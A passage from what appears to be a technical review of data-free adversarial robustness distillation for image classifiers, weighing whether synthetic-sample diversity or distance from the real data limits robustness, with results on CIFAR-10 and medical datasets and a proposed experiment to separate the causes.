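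Like DSS, the weighting rule makes some images with a low class weight. Both may produce more varied images, but they also make the teacher less confident, which Lee and Chung's theory suggests could help by itself. Some of the gain that Lee and colleagues attribute to diversity may therefore come from less confident labels. Measuring the teacher's confidence on both sets of images would be an easy check of this.

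*Out of Thin Air* compares eight earlier methods using the same distillation loss, and the results give little support to the idea that diversity is the deciding factor. Contrastive model inversion, which rewards differences between images, produced the least robust ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, at 20.38%. It did better in tests by Li and colleagues, where it reached 26.87% and slightly beat DeepInversion. Li and colleagues also describe the images from contrastive model inversion and from another method called Fast as collapsed and of very low visual quality. Yet their student trained with Fast reached 33.19%, eight points more than the one trained with DeepInversion.

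#### How much FERD's changes add

FERD makes more images of the weak classes, and the least robust one ended up with a sampling weight of 31% instead of 10%.

FERD also changes the images. It first identifies the teacher's fragile features, which a little noise easily disturbs, and adjusts each image until these features alone favour no particular class. It then attacks the images while keeping the teacher's predictions spread over all classes, so that the attacks do not all push towards the same few. Li and colleagues describe the resulting samples as complementary.

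The effect on average robustness was small. Under a 20-step PGD attack, ResNet-18 had 55.10% robust accuracy with the full method, 54.38% without the new class proportions, and 53.46% without the complementary samples. The new proportions helped the weakest class more, raising it from 34.6% to 38.6%. So most of the student's robustness came from the robust teacher and the basic image-generation method, and refining the mix of samples added one or two points.

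### Varied images from the wrong domain

Using CIFAR-10 photographs to train medical classifiers tests what variety can do without similarity to the original data. The photographs are real, sharp and varied, but they show animals and vehicles. Lee and colleagues compared three sources of images for ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy:

| Medical collection | Original data | CIFAR-10 photographs | DataFreeShield |
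|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 70.36% | 0.00% | 19.29% |
| Pathology | 49.35% | 0.00% | 25.38% |
| Tissue | 34.25% | 0.00% | 31.57% |
| Organ scans, axial | 80.75% | 30.28% | 44.90% |
| Organ scans, coronal | 80.55% | 36.53% | 42.56% |
| Organ scans, sagittal | 61.95% | 15.41% | 24.31% |
| Skin lesions | 63.01% | 42.39% | 61.85% |

The zero for photographs on blood cells is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee and colleagues mark the photograph runs on blood cells and pathology as not having converged, and clean accuracy on blood cells was only 9%. The tissue run also ended at zero, but they do not mark it as unconverged. On all three sets of organ scans, photographs gave some robustness, though less than half as much as the original data did.

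These results show that variety among the samples is not enough. Low diversity could still be the main limit, because diversity is relative to the real data, and photographs of horses and lorries contain almost none of the variety found in blood cells. By this definition, a set far from the real data also has low diversity, so low diversity and distance from the real data partly overlap as explanations.

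DataFreeShield came within 1.2 points of the original data on skin lesions, but a high share of ordinary moles (nevi) in the test set may explain this result. The images come from a larger dataset, HAM10000, and *Deep Learning based Novel Cascaded Approach for Skin Lesion Analysis* (Innani, 2023) lists 66.95% of its images as moles. If the test set has similar proportions, a classifier that always answered "mole" would score about 67%, and no attack could change its answer. Clean accuracy was 66.98% with DataFreeShield and 66.90% with the original data, so both students may have been answering "mole" most of the time.

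Another flaw in the collection is that 641 lesions appear in both the training and the test images, as Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) found in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*.

The good result on tissue is suspect for the same reason. With DataFreeShield, accuracy fell only from 32.07% to 31.57% under attack, as it would if the network gave nearly the same answer to every image. On blood cells and organ scans, where the students' clean accuracy was much higher, DataFreeShield was 36 to 51 points behind the original data.

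Evidence from other fields also suggests that samples must match the target. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) trained language models to resist harmful requests. It generated 1,000 prompts for each kind of harmful behaviour, then trained one model on the 16 from each set that were most likely to draw out the harmful response and another on the 16 least likely. The first model reached 78% robustness and the second 39%. Training on one well-chosen prompt per behaviour gave 46%, more than training on 16 poor ones. The experiment did not control for diversity, so the better prompts may also have differed more from one another.

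*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained deepfake detectors against several kinds of attack. Training against the more varied attacks helped when the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, but helped less when they came from a different one.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out how much low diversity matters, one would have to change the diversity of a synthetic set while keeping its fidelity, labels and size the same. Turning up the guidance of a diffusion model would not work. Stronger guidance makes images more recognisable and less varied at the same time, and *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* found no clear relationship between its strength and coverage. Selecting images from a large pool would be better:

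1. Synthesise 300,000 images from one CIFAR-10 teacher. At the speed that Lee and colleagues report for WRN-28-10, this would take about 108 GPU-hours.
2. Label every image with the same independent classifier, trained on real photographs, and record how confidently it recognises each one.
3. Choose two sets of 60,000 with equal class proportions and equal recognisability. Fill one with images that closely resemble one another, and spread the other as widely as possible within each class.
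4. Train identical students with the same number of updates, and test them on real photographs with AutoAttack. Repeat with several random starts.
5. Do the same with smaller sets of real photographs, some similar and some varied. This would show what low diversity costs when every image is realistic and correctly labelled.

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) provides suitable measures. It scores recognisability by how well a pretrained classifier identifies the intended classes, and diversity by how widely image features vary within a class. Any single measure can mislead, so the two sets should also differ on a second measure of diversity.

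If the varied inverted images closed most of the 19-point gap at 4/255, low diversity would be the main limit. If they improved robustness by only a few points while varied photographs improved it by many, the distribution gap would be the likelier cause. A small gain would be harder to interpret if the pool contained little variety, so the sets of real photographs are necessary.

No one appears to have run this experiment. In the nearest one in adversarial training, Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues added copies of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs to the training set (*Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, 2025). This increases the number of images without changing their fidelity, labels or variety. Robust accuracy did not improve, and clean accuracy fell from 41.16% without copies to 27.39% at a duplication rate of 30% and 20.90% at 60%. In ordinary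 training, copies raised clean accuracy from 70.72% to 75.11%.

This result supports the claim that adding images without adding variety does not help, but the training itself looks faulty. Copies should act much like extra passes over the same photographs, which would not normally halve clean accuracy. Even the starting accuracy of 41% is less than half of what other adversarially trained networks reach. The experiment also changed only the number of images, and an experiment that changes their variety while keeping the number constant is still missing.

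An experiment on text comes closer to the missing one. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) generated several sets of school mathematics problems from seed examples of varying diversity and fine-tuned a small language model on each. Accuracy on real problems rose with the diversity of the set. Its correlation with fidelity was fairly strong and negative (−0.67) but not statistically significant, and the number of sets may have been too small. The experiment measured only ordinary accuracy, and it used a capable generator with real examples to start from, which a developer who has only a trained classifier would lack.
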